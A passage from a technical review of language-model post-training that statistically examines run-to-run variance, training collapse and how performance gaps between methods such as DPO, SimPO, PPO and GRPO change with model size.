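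F = 8.08 / 0.56 = 14.5, with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, two-sided p ≈ 0.12

The 95% interval for the ratio of the true SD at 3B to the true SD at 1.5B runs from 0.6 to 108, so DPO could be somewhat more stable at the larger size or about a hundred times less stable.

In the larger set of DPO variants, plain DPO at 1.5B had an SD of 2.27 over five seeds, close to the 2.84 at 3B, which weakens the case further. The 3B scores also depend heavily on whether the model wrote its answer in the required format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% when the format had to match exactly and 62.9% when a more flexible program extracted the answer. The original DPO run at 3B scored 16.5% with exact matching and 42.9% with flexible extraction. The gap between the two repeated runs may therefore reflect differences in formatting more than in arithmetic.

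*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found a large spread between runs at 35B, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, an SD of 4.4 points. Accuracy on logic questions was 35.6% in the low run, compared with 56.2% and 54.0% in the other two. The answer to each logic question in this test is true, false or unknown. In one configuration, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3% without affecting the other two classes. The study attributes this to a shift in the model's default answer from "true" to "unknown", with no loss of reasoning ability.

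All three models reasoned in Greek, and their median reasoning lengths were 132, 148 and 152 words. Relative to the mean, the lengths varied slightly more than the accuracies (an SD of 7% against 6%), although the study presents these results as evidence that behaviour is more stable than accuracy. The effect on length is easy to detect because it is large, as fine-tuning cut the reasoning from about 1,000 words. The language measure can't show much variation because all three runs were already at its maximum.

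These three runs show that a large parameter count doesn't guarantee stable results, but they can't show how variation changes with model size, because the project didn't repeat the experiment on a smaller model. It is also unclear what size to assign this model in such a comparison, since it uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token.

Supervised fine-tuning results at 8B and 70B also give no evidence that variation declines with model size. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open recipe for training models after pretraining, compares several seeds at both sizes and concludes that performance "noticeably varies" with the seed. At 8B, the default seed averaged 59.9 over a set of benchmarks, and the best model soup (a model made by averaging the weights of two runs) scored 60.2. At 70B, the figures were 71.8 and 72.5. The best single run was comparable to the best soup, so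 the best seed probably beat the default by roughly 0.3 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B. These gaps are a less informative measure of spread than an SD would be.

The task can affect run-to-run variation at least as much as the model does. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports many fine-tuning runs of BERT, in which the seed mattered most on small datasets. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variances over five seeds correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on RTE, 3.6 on COPA and 3.5 on MultiRC, which are all tests of language understanding.

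Averaging over several tests can also make a model look steadier. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7B model to learn from its own outputs, with three seeds. The three runs averaged 38.1, 39.2 and 37.1 over four mathematics competitions, an SD of 1.1 points. On single competitions, the SD ranged from 0.5 to 3.4 points. A reader who compared a small model's SD on one competition with the SD of a large model's average over many could easily mistake the difference for an effect of model size.

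### How often runs fail at each size

Huang and colleagues describe over-optimised PPO runs only at 1B, which would mean that two of the four 1B runs failed and none of the eight larger runs did. If failures were equally likely at every size, two failures would both be among the four 1B runs 9% of the time. If the larger models had a 25% failure rate, all eight of their runs would still succeed 10% of the time.

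Each policy was also trained with a reward model of its own size. The 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed 73% and 77% of the time. Since GPT-3.5 also judged the final summaries, a 1B policy optimized too far against its reward model was likely to do badly. Training a 1B policy with a 6.9B reward model would help show whether policy size or reward quality caused the failures.

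Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied training collapse in RLVR, which they define as a sudden, severe drop in reward. To save time, many systems generate text with one copy of the model while another copy learns, and update the first copy only occasionally. The learning copy therefore trains on text from an older version of itself, and training can collapse if it has moved too far from that version. Over-optimisation in Huang and colleagues' runs was different, because the reward stayed high while the summaries got worse.

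The team trained 1B and 3B Llama models on the same mathematics problems, with three refresh intervals and four learning rates. The number of updates before collapse, shown in the table, was the same for both sizes in each of the 12 settings.

| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
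| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training was stable when the product of the refresh interval and the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when the product was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The number of updates before a collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate. Tripling the model's size changed neither pattern.

The match is less exact than it looks. The team recorded collapses only at refreshes, so the true times could differ by several updates. The settings are also far enough apart that one model's stability limit could be almost twice the other's without changing any cell in the table.

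Qwen3-8B lasted twice as long at the same learning rates, which might be because of its size, its different model family or its different training problems. With refreshes every 16 updates, it collapsed at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and stayed stable at 10⁻⁷, just as the Llama models did.

Song and colleagues ran most settings with one seed but repeated some of the 3B runs. With refreshes every 32 updates and a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, all three seeds were recorded as collapsing after 320 updates. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, a fifth lower, none of three seeds collapsed within 500 updates. A model size's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the training settings. If researchers use one learning rate for every size, a difference in failure rates may mostly reflect which size was closest to its stability limit.

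### What else changes along with size

The 32B code models and the 35B Greek model have similar parameter counts, but their SDs differ roughly tenfold. The Greek project trained LoRA adapters, which start from random weights, with a learning rate more than a thousand times that of the code project. Adapters usually take higher learning rates, but the gap is rarely that large. The Greek project also scored one answer per question and required each answer to end with a specific line, while the code project averaged ten attempts per problem. Any of these differences could affect run-to-run variation more than model size does.

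Because large models are expensive to train, developers are more likely to use adapters or compressed weights for them. These choices can greatly affect the spread between runs: in Verma, using 4-bit weights lowered the SD threefold. Li compared LoRA with full training at 3B to check whether adapters explained changes in the ranking, and found similar average scores. But Li didn't repeat the LoRA runs, so the comparison can't show whether adapters change the spread.

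Larger models also tend to score higher, and scores near 100% have less room to vary. If runs differ by a fixed amount in log-odds, log( p / (1 − p) ), the SD of the score is roughly:

SD of score ≈ p(1 − p) · SD of log-odds

If the SD across runs is 0.1 in log-odds, the SD of the score is 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, 1.6 at 80% and 0.9 at 90%. A drop in the score's SD between a small model at 50% and a large one at 90% might therefore reflect only the difference in accuracy.

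This can't explain much of the difference between the code models. The 32B models' accuracy is about 62%, which gives a p(1 − p) of 0.236. The maximum is 0.25, so the 7B models' position on the accuracy scale could have raised their SD by at most 6%.

The same adjustment makes Li's two DPO runs at 3B look more variable, because their scores were so low. In log-odds, the comparison with the three runs at 1.5B has a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.12. Replacing those three runs with the five-seed DPO results at 1.5B raises the p-value to about 0.13. The result depends too much on the use of log-odds and the choice of comparison runs to support a claim that larger models are less stable.

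The randomness in a model's answers may also change with size. If a larger model answers more consistently, the measured SD of scores between runs will fall even if training varies just as much. Researchers can check this by testing one finished model several times at each size and subtracting the variance of those repeats from the variance between runs.

Using the same settings at every size, as Huang and colleagues did, removes many of these differences, but one learning rate may suit some sizes better than others. Tuning the learning rate for each size avoids that problem, but then model size and learning rate change together. Researchers could instead train several runs at each of a few learning rates for every size. This would show whether the larger model varies less at its own best learning rate, and whether it fails over a narrower or wider range of learning rates.

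## What comparisons of methods at several model sizes have found

Li reported the most striking change in ranking, between DPO and SimPO on school arithmetic. DPO won by 7.9 points at 0.5B, 10.4 at 1.5B and 7.5 at 3B, but lost by 2.0 at 7B. SimPO went from the worst of the supervised and offline methods to the best, and Li recommends it over the others for training adapters on models of 7B or more.

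This is a claim about an interaction, a change in the gap between two methods from one size to another:

change = (A − B at the larger size) − (A − B at the smaller size)

With n runs of each method at each size and the same SD throughout, the standard error of the change in the gap from one size to another is 2 · SD/√n, compared with √2 · SD/√n for the gap at a single size. Detecting a 2-point change therefore takes twice as many runs per method and size as detecting a 2-point gap, and four times as many runs in total. A reversal is even harder to establish, because method A has to be clearly ahead at one size and method B at the other.

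### Does SimPO overtake DPO at 7B?

DPO's lead over SimPO at 1.5B is clear for the settings Li used. Each method has three separate runs, and the 95% interval for the gap is 5.6 to 15.2 points. The 3B figure comes from two runs of DPO and one of SimPO. At 7B, Li ran two seeds per method, but a sampler bug made their scores identical, so there is effectively one run of each.

The 7B gap is small relative to its uncertainty. If the two models' answers were unrelated, item sampling alone would give it a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Li released the raw outputs, which would allow a more precise paired calculation. Seeds add further variance. The pooled SD between seeds was 1.46 points for the five methods that Li retrained at 1.5B. If runs varied as much at 7B, two single runs would have to differ by 4.6 points to be significant. If they varied half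 as much, the threshold would be 2.3 points, which is still larger than the gap.

The scoring rule matters even more. Li's main results use strict format matching, while a lenient rule takes the last number in the response as the answer. The table shows scores under both rules for the original runs, before Li fixed the bug.

| Size | DPO, strict | SimPO, strict | DPO, lenient | SimPO, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
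| 1.5B | 51.18 | 43.44 | 49.81 | 43.06 |
| 3B | 16.45 | 6.90 | 42.91 | 40.56 |
| 7B | 83.85 | 85.82 | 84.99 | 80.97 |

Under the lenient rule, DPO leads at all three sizes, by 6.8, 2.4 and 4.0 points, so the reversal disappears. But the lenient rule isn't a better measure of arithmetic at 7B. SimPO's model gave a correct and properly marked answer to 85.8% of the questions, so its lenient score of 81.0% is too low. Presumably the model sometimes kept writing after the answer, and the lenient rule picked up a later number. Taking the higher of the two scores for each 7B model gives SimPO 85.8% and DPO 85.0%, a difference well within item sampling error.

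The 3B scores are weak evidence about arithmetic ability. After training, the lenient scores were 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. The untrained model scored 62.9%, so all three methods seem to have made the model worse. The gap between DPO and SimPO in strict scores at this size mostly reflects how often each model used the required format.

Adapters are another possible cause of the reversal, because only the 7B runs used them. Li argues against this because adapters and full training gave similar scores at 3B. However, two of the three adapter scores, 18.04 for SFT and 6.90 for SimPO, are identical to those of the original full-training runs. Two training methods could produce the same number of correct answers by chance, but two matches out of three suggest that some of these results may be copies. Li also used the same learning rate, 10⁻⁶, for both kinds of training,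 although adapters usually take a higher one. No 7B model had full training, so the 3B comparison can't rule out an effect of adapters at 7B.

The results support a large lead for DPO at 1.5B that had largely or entirely disappeared by 7B, but they don't show that SimPO is better at 7B. Part of DPO's lead at 1.5B may come from SimPO's untuned settings.

### A reversal that holds up better

The ranking of SFT and DPO also reverses in Li's results. SFT tied with DPO at 0.5B and led by 5.3 points at 1.5B and 3.9 at 3B, then trailed by 7.4 at 7B. The lenient rule gives the same pattern, with SFT ahead by 5.8 points at 1.5B and 1.4 at 3B, then behind by 4.7 at 7B. The 7B gap exceeds the 4.6-point threshold for single runs under both rules, but only barely under the lenient one.

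This reversal is provisional because it depends on one distinct run of each method at 7B, and adapters could have affected SFT and DPO differently. SFT also trained on the written solutions that come with the arithmetic problems, while DPO trained on pairs of answers generated by the model. A 7B model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to learn from those solutions, so the training data could explain the reversal as much as the algorithms do.

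KTO and IPO also scored higher than DPO at 1.5B, by 2.1 and 3.2 points, but lower at 7B, by 3.6 and 2.5 points. Only IPO's lead at 1.5B is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.8 points. Neither 7B gap reaches the threshold for single runs, so these results do not establish that the ranking reverses between the two sizes.

### Gaps that shrink

The best-known example of a gap that shrinks with model size is the gain from RLHF itself. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared GLM models from 9B to 200B before and after RLHF. With a 32B reward model, the average gain over SFT on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points at 9B to 1.9 at 200B. The gain also shrank as the policy model grew when they used a 200B reward model.

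Hou and colleagues reported no repeated runs or error bars for this trend. If each test had 500 questions, the 2.5-point fall would have a standard error of about 2.4 points from item sampling in an unpaired comparison. Pairing would reduce that, but seed variance would add to it. The gain fell with both reward models, which makes the trend more believable, but the two series aren't independent. At each size, both gains are measured from the same SFT model's score, so an unluckily low SFT score at 9B would raise both.

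Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether larger policies would remove the advantage of online training. They trained T5 models with 770M, 3B and 11B parameters using the IPO loss. Online training used new responses from the current model, while offline training used a fixed set of preference pairs. To evaluate each policy, they used an 11B preference model in place of human raters to compare its responses with a fixed opponent's on 2,048 prompts.

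For each method and size, Tang and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the win rates across all settings and divided it by the online figure. The offline results slowly approached the online ones as the models grew, but it was unclear whether the gap would ever close. When they trained offline on a shuffled copy of the data that an online run had generated, the gap narrowed much faster with model size on two of three tasks.

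Dividing the offline result by the online result can make a constant gap look smaller. If the online and offline win rates were 50% and 40% for a small model and 80% and 70% for a large one, the ratio would rise from 0.80 to 0.875, although the gap was 10 points both times. Peak win rates improved with size in this study, so the division could explain some of the narrowing. Tang and colleagues also used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger models to save compute. The charts have no error bars for the trend, and pooling many checkpoints doesn't replace independent runs. The evidence that online training stayed ahead is stronger than the evidence for how quickly its lead shrank.

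Larger models also seem to be hurt less by training on stale data, meaning text generated by an earlier version of the model. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 410M, 1B and 2.8B parameters. Each model generated enough text for N updates, trained on it, and then generated more. The data was always fresh at N = 1, while at N = 64 the model generated text only four times in a run of 256 updates. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the final summaries against human-written ones.

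With online DPO, the 410M policy did much worse at some of the higher values of N, while the 2.8B policy stayed close to its best result even at N = 64. Increasing the size of the reward model didn't have this effect. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven values of N at each size, which makes the pattern more convincing than a single comparison would, but they gave no measure of seed variance for these results, so one unlucky run could account for an outlying point. They compared online DPO with PPO only at 410M, where PPO did best on fresh data and online DPO did best on stale data, so the comparison doesn't show how model size affects their ranking.

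Song and colleagues later trained 1B and 3B models with GRPO. Both collapsed at the same settings, with no sign that the larger one tolerated stale data better. This result and the earlier one can both be right, since the earlier one concerns a gradual loss of quality and this one a sudden failure. The algorithms and tasks also differed.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, traced the harm from stale data to a few samples that dominate each update. Training gives each sample a weight w, the probability that the current model assigns to the text divided by the probability that the older model assigned to it. The effective sample size is:

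(Σw)² / Σw²

If 99 samples have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, together they carry about as much information as four equally weighted samples. A collapse in this effective sample size reliably predicted noisier updates in mathematics, reasoning and tool-use experiments. Measuring it at several model sizes could show whether larger models tolerate stale data because their sample weights stay more even.

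Size also affects how easily direct methods over-optimise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss. They used seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and size. Win rates first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the SFT model. This curve fitted the results well:

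R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

R is the win rate, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Two methods trained with the same penalty can end up at different distances from the SFT model, one near its peak and the other past it. The gap between them at one penalty can therefore change with model size even if their best results stay equally far apart.

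Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1B models drifted furthest and started to get worse almost at once with every method. The 6.9B models were less prone to this, and with IPO they showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC performed similarly. Each win rate came from only 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%, so small differences between the methods at any one size are unreliable. The effect of size is better supported because it appeared with all three methods and over a range of penalties.

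In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and either DPO or GRPO. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14B parameters with five splits, from no SFT to SFT alone, and counted a split as near-optimal if its score was within a set percentage of the best. When that percentage was 10%, near-optimal splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks for a Llama 8B and a Qwen 7B model. The near-optimal range generally widened as models grew, which suggests that the choice of split matters less for larger models.

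Part of this widening could come from the definition. A 5% tolerance allows a better model to lose more points, 4 from a peak of 80 compared with 2 from a peak of 40. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that larger models are inherently less sensitive to the split. Noise can have a similar effect. If five splits were equally good and runs had an SD of 1.5 points, the best and worst would differ by about 3.5 points on average, so with a peak of 40, some splits would fail the test by chance. If larger models vary less between runs, more of their splits would pass even if the true differences were the same.

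Wang and colleagues also found that splits that were near-optimal for small models usually remained near-optimal for larger ones, and that this held more reliably than the single best split remaining the best. But when most splits are near-optimal for the larger model, one picked at random will probably work too. The finding is useful for avoiding poor splits, but it isn't evidence that the best split can be found using small models.

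### Gaps that persist

*The Illusion of Diversity* provides the clearest evidence of a constant gap. In its RLVR comparison, the method compared with GRPO led by an average of 2.2 points at both 1.5B and 7B. The estimated change in the gap is 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of about ±0.5 if the leads from the three seeds at each size are independent. A large change is therefore unlikely, at least in mathematics.

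Noukhovitch and colleagues found that ordinary online DPO and an asynchronous version whose training data was one update old reached similar win rates and KL divergences at 410M, 1B and 2.8B. The asynchronous version finished about 25% sooner at 2.8B. With an 8B Llama chatbot, both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers. That tie comes from one pair of runs and doesn't establish equivalence. If the test had 500 prompts, the unpaired 95% interval for the difference would be about ±6 points before allowing for seed variance.

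Hou and colleagues varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 9B, and PPO and GRPO also scored close to each other there. With four sampled answers per prompt, GRPO trailed PPO by 0.3 points with a 9B reward model and led by 0.1 with a 32B one, averaged over five tests. With 16 answers, GRPO led by 0.1 with the 9B reward model and 0.3 with the 32B one. Some differences on individual tests were larger, such as a 3-point lead for PPO on LiveCodeBench in one setting. These results show no sign of a trend, but they can't show what would happen with larger policies.

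In Li's study, the choice of method hardly affected scores on tests unrelated to the training data. On the average of three general reasoning tests, the best and worst trained models differed by 0.5 points at 1.5B and 0.7 at 7B. The gaps on school arithmetic were large at both sizes because the models were trained on it, so a trend on one test may not apply to a method's performance in general.

### Gaps that widen

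Li's online method, SGRPO, trailed DPO by 1.5 points at 0.5B and led it by 8.9 at 1.5B. The 1.5B lead is well established, with three runs of each method and a 95% interval of about 7.4 to 10.5 points. The 0.5B deficit is within item sampling error, so the results support a larger advantage for SGRPO at 1.5B more than a change in which method is better. Li suggests that the larger model solves enough problems for its own correct answers to become useful training data. But the tests also differed, since only the 1.5B prompts included worked examples, eight before each question. Li didn't run SGRPO at 3B or 7B, so it is unknown whether its lead continues to grow.

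In Kim and colleagues' comparison of RePO and KTO, RePO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller at 4B than at 1.7B on the raw measure, but larger after length control. Both changes are under a point and come from one trained model per method and size, so neither is evidence of a trend.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* analyses theoretically which method performs best when the reward model or the policy can't represent the ideal solution. The answer can be RLHF, DPO or online DPO, depending on what each model can't represent. Enlarging the policy while keeping the same reward model changes the relative capacities of the two models, so it could shift the comparison in either direction.

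### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the gaps in order of model size, smallest first. A positive number means the first method was ahead. "Distinct runs" counts identical copies once.

| Comparison | Sizes | Runs per method and size | Measure | Gap in points | Support for a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO − SimPO (Li) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 1 distinct; 3; 2 and 1; 1 distinct | GSM8K, strict format | 7.9, 10.4, 7.5, −2.0 | Lead shrinks by 7B; reversal unproven |
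| SFT − DPO (Li) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 1 distinct; 3; 1 and 2; 1 distinct | GSM8K, strict format | 0.0, 5.3, 3.9, −7.4 | Provisional reversal |
| KTO − DPO (Li) | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 1 distinct; 3; 1 and 2; 1 distinct | GSM8K, strict format | −0.2, 2.1, 0.9, −3.6 | Too uncertain |
| SGRPO − DPO (Li) | 0.5B, 1.5B | 3 and 1 distinct; 3 | GSM8K, strict format | −1.5, 8.9 | Widens, but test prompts differed |
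| RLHF − SFT (Hou and colleagues) | 9B to 200B | No repeats reported | Mean of three reasoning tests | 4.4 falling to 1.9 | Shrinkage plausible; no error bars |
| Online − offline IPO (Tang and colleagues) | 770M, 3B, 11B | Many settings pooled | Win rate relative to online | Charted only | Online lead persists; slow shrinkage uncertain |
| Fresh − stale data, online DPO (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | 410M, 1B, 2.8B | One point per value of N | Win rate and KL | Charted only | Shrinkage likely; no error bars |
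| Synchronous − asynchronous online DPO (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | 410M, 1B, 2.8B | One curve per version | Win rate and KL | No visible gap | No sign of change; equivalence untested |
| DPO, IPO and SLiC (Rafailov and colleagues) | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 7, each with a different penalty | Win rate on 256 prompts | Charted only | Over-optimisation eases; ranking changes unclear |
| SFT–DPO and SFT–GRPO splits (Wang and colleagues) | Up to 14B | Averaged over training budgets | Range of near-optimal splits | Not a single gap | Range widens, partly by definition |
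| Rival − GRPO (*The Illusion of Diversity*) | 1.5B, 7B | 3 | Mean of six mathematics tests | 2.2, 2.2 | Persists; change 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| RePO − KTO (Kim and colleagues) | 1.7B, 4B | 1 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 1.9, 2.8 | Too uncertain |

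## Why a gap between methods can shrink or become unclear in larger models

A gap between two methods can look smaller in larger models because the methods produce more similar models at that size. It can also look smaller, or become indistinguishable from noise, because the experiment has become worse at detecting a difference that still exists. More training runs or a better test would solve the second problem, but in the first case they would only confirm that the gap had shrunk. Researchers can often tell which explanation applies because each possible cause has consequences they can check.

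### Scores near 100%

Two methods that both score close to 100% can't differ by much in accuracy. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a method could add the same amount d to the log-odds at every model size while its lead in accuracy shrinks. Accuracy as a function of the log-odds x is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and the slope of that curve is:

dp/dx = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

For a small d, the accuracy gap is therefore about d · p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy midway between the two methods. The table uses d = 0.2, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.22. It assumes an unpaired comparison on 1,319 questions and an SD between seeds of 0.1 in log-odds.

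| Accuracy | Gap | Item sampling error of the gap | Gap ÷ item error | SD between seeds | Gap ÷ seed SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.9 points | 2.6 | 2.5 points | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 | 0.5 points | 2.0 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), but item sampling error shrinks only in proportion to the square root of p(1 − p), so the gap becomes harder to detect with the same test set. At 95% accuracy, it would take about 6,900 questions to detect the gap as reliably as 1,319 questions do at 50%. If seed noise is constant in log-odds, it shrinks by the same factor as the gap, and the number of training runs needed to overcome it doesn't change. If the seed SD instead stayed at 2.5 points, the last ratio would fall to 0.4 at 95% accuracy. There is too little evidence on how seed variance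 changes with model size to say which assumption is more accurate.

The formula gives an upper bound on the expected gap, because questions differ in difficulty. If success rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6 instead of 1/4, and d = 0.2 produces a gap of 3.3 points instead of 5.0. Questions that a model always or never solves add nothing to the gap.

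If the ceiling alone explains the change, the gap should stay constant in log-odds and grow again on harder questions that the larger models solve about half the time. In Li's comparison of DPO and SimPO, the gap did not stay constant in log-odds. In the repaired runs at 1.5B, DPO averaged 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%, a difference of 0.42 in log-odds. Both 7B models scored near 85%, where the same difference would give DPO a lead of 5.5 points. SimPO led by 2.0 points instead, so the ceiling accounts for less than half of the change.

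Below 50% accuracy, a constant effect in log-odds would instead look like a widening gap as accuracy rises, because p(1 − p) increases from 0.16 at 20% to 0.25 at 50%.

### A reward model that doesn't improve with the policy

In a 2024 study, Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed at 32B and found that the gain from RLHF shrank from 4.4 points for a 9B model to 1.9 points for a 200B model. A ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain this. The 9B model started at 48% on MATH, 28% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 21% on LiveCodeBench (programming). If RLHF raised the log-odds of a correct answer equally at both sizes, the gain in points would shrink this much only if the 200B model scored about 90% on all three benchmarks, which a model of that generation probably didn't.

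Hou and colleagues suspect errors in the reward model. A policy can learn only the distinctions that its reward model can make, and a larger policy may already avoid most of the mistakes that the reward model can detect. If so, a better reward model should restore some of the gain. With a 9B policy and four sampled answers per prompt in PPO, replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one raised the average gain on the same tests from 2.8 to about 4.5 points. But the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of chat quality. Gains also fell as the policy got larger under a 200B reward model, so a mismatch in size can't fully explain the decline.

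Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported a similar pattern two years earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and measured how much gold reward a policy gained when optimised against one of the smaller models. With the same reward model, a 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B policy. Gold reward has no maximum, so a ceiling like the 100% limit on percentages doesn't explain the smaller gain.

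The larger policy didn't exploit the reward model's errors more, either. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and it fell short of the smaller reward model's predictions by nearly the same amount. The simplest reading is that the 6B policy started with better answers and had less room to improve. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, mostly with default PPO settings, and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

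Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that a given amount of preference data can support:

gain ≤ SD_quality · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2qM) ) )

K is how far the policy may move from its starting point in KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. SD_quality is the spread in true quality among the possible answers. Once K exceeds the logarithm of 2qM, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it slowly. For example, increasing 2qM from 10,000 to 100,000 raises it by only 12%. The formula also suggests that gains could shrink with policy size. If a larger model's answers vary less in quality, SD_quality is smaller, and selecting among them with any reward model improves quality less.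 Aouad and colleagues generated all their answers with one 4B model, so their experiments don't test this.

Later work supports the idea that the reward model limits the gain, but not that its parameter count determines the limit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained one 7B policy with reward models from 7B to 72B, and the largest gave the highest scores on Arena-Hard. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a Llama policy trained with a 7B reward model scored 6.7% higher on average than one trained with a 72B reward model, although the 7B model had the advantage of comparing each answer with a reference answer. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different starting policies gained most from different reward models. A study that uses one reward model for every policy size may therefore suit some sizes better than others.

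Gains can also grow with model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF's benefit on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was greater in larger models. Gao and colleagues point out that Bai's team enlarged the reward model along with the policy.

Two recent studies measured success by whether answers were correct, so their results apply more to RLVR than to preference training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found about the same gain from reinforcement learning at 1B and 4B on mathematics problems, while adding mathematical text to the pretraining data increased the gain substantially. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that larger models improved slightly faster with additional reinforcement learning when the amount of pretraining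 data was fixed. Both results would be expected if the learned reward model causes the shrinkage, but the tasks and model sizes differ too much from Hou's for the comparison to be conclusive.

With a fixed judge, the gap between methods can even widen as the policy grows. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained story-writing policies with online DPO, using preferences from 4B language models that either answered immediately or reasoned first. The paper compared the policies using Elo ratings, a form of log-odds, computed from a separate 32B evaluator's verdicts. Measured by peak rating, policies trained with the immediate judge trailed those trained with the reasoning judge by 35 points at 0.6B, but led by 113 at 1.7B, 135 at 4B and 302 at 8B. With the reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy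 peaked at about step 320, so the gap also depends on when training stops.

### Failures at the small size

When some of one method's runs collapse in small models, this can make the gap between the methods' averages larger than the gap between their successful runs. Suppose successful runs average 60% for method A and 58% for method B at every size. At 1B, a quarter of B's runs collapse to 18%, and at 7B none do. B's mean at 1B is 0.75 · 58 + 0.25 · 18 = 48%, so the gap falls from 12 points at 1B to 2 at 7B, although the successful runs average the same at both sizes.

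With three runs of B at 1B, the observed trend depends heavily on luck. If no run collapses (a 42% chance), the gap looks constant at about 2 points. If exactly one collapses (also a 42% chance), the gap seems to fall from about 15 points to 2.

If this explanation is right, the gap should be stable once researchers compare failure rates and successful runs separately. Huang and colleagues' two failed 1B PPO runs show why the separation matters. Failures can also be less visible than a collapse. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests given without examples, but raised those of their 13B and 52B models. They warn that conclusions from small models alone could be wrong for larger ones. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of models that write code in the Q programming language, GRPO typically lowered the pass rate at 1.5B, while the 14B and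 32B models improved. A comparison of GRPO with supervised training would therefore have found a gap that widened in GRPO's favor as model size increased.

A method's lead in small models may also come from longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models trained with DPO-style methods relied more on simple features such as length. If the judge favors length, a method could have a large lead at 1B that disappears at 7B because the larger model no longer pads its answers. Length-controlled win rates would show a smaller lead at 1B.

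A larger model can fail where a smaller one succeeds, particularly if their designs differ. Verma describes severe collapses in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, when the training algorithm weights each token separately. A method that works at 8B could therefore lose its advantage in a larger model of this type.

### Judges that can't separate two good answers

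A win rate shrinks towards 50% if the judge can't tell the answers apart. Suppose a judge ranks the answers correctly on a share c of the prompts and guesses on the rest, and the true win rate w is the same on both kinds of prompt. The measured win rate is:

0.5 + c · (w − 0.5)

If one method's true win rate against another is 60% and the judge picks at random when it can't rank a pair, the expected measured win rate is 58% when the judge can rank 80% of the pairs and 53% when it can rank only 30%. On 500 prompts, the lead over 50% falls from 3.6 standard errors to 1.3, even though the true win rate is the same.

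Letting the judge declare a tie makes the win rate less noisy. If the weaker judge called ties instead of guessing, and each tie counted as half a win, the win rate would still be 53%, but its standard error would fall from 2.2 points to 1.2. The lead would then be 2.5 standard errors.

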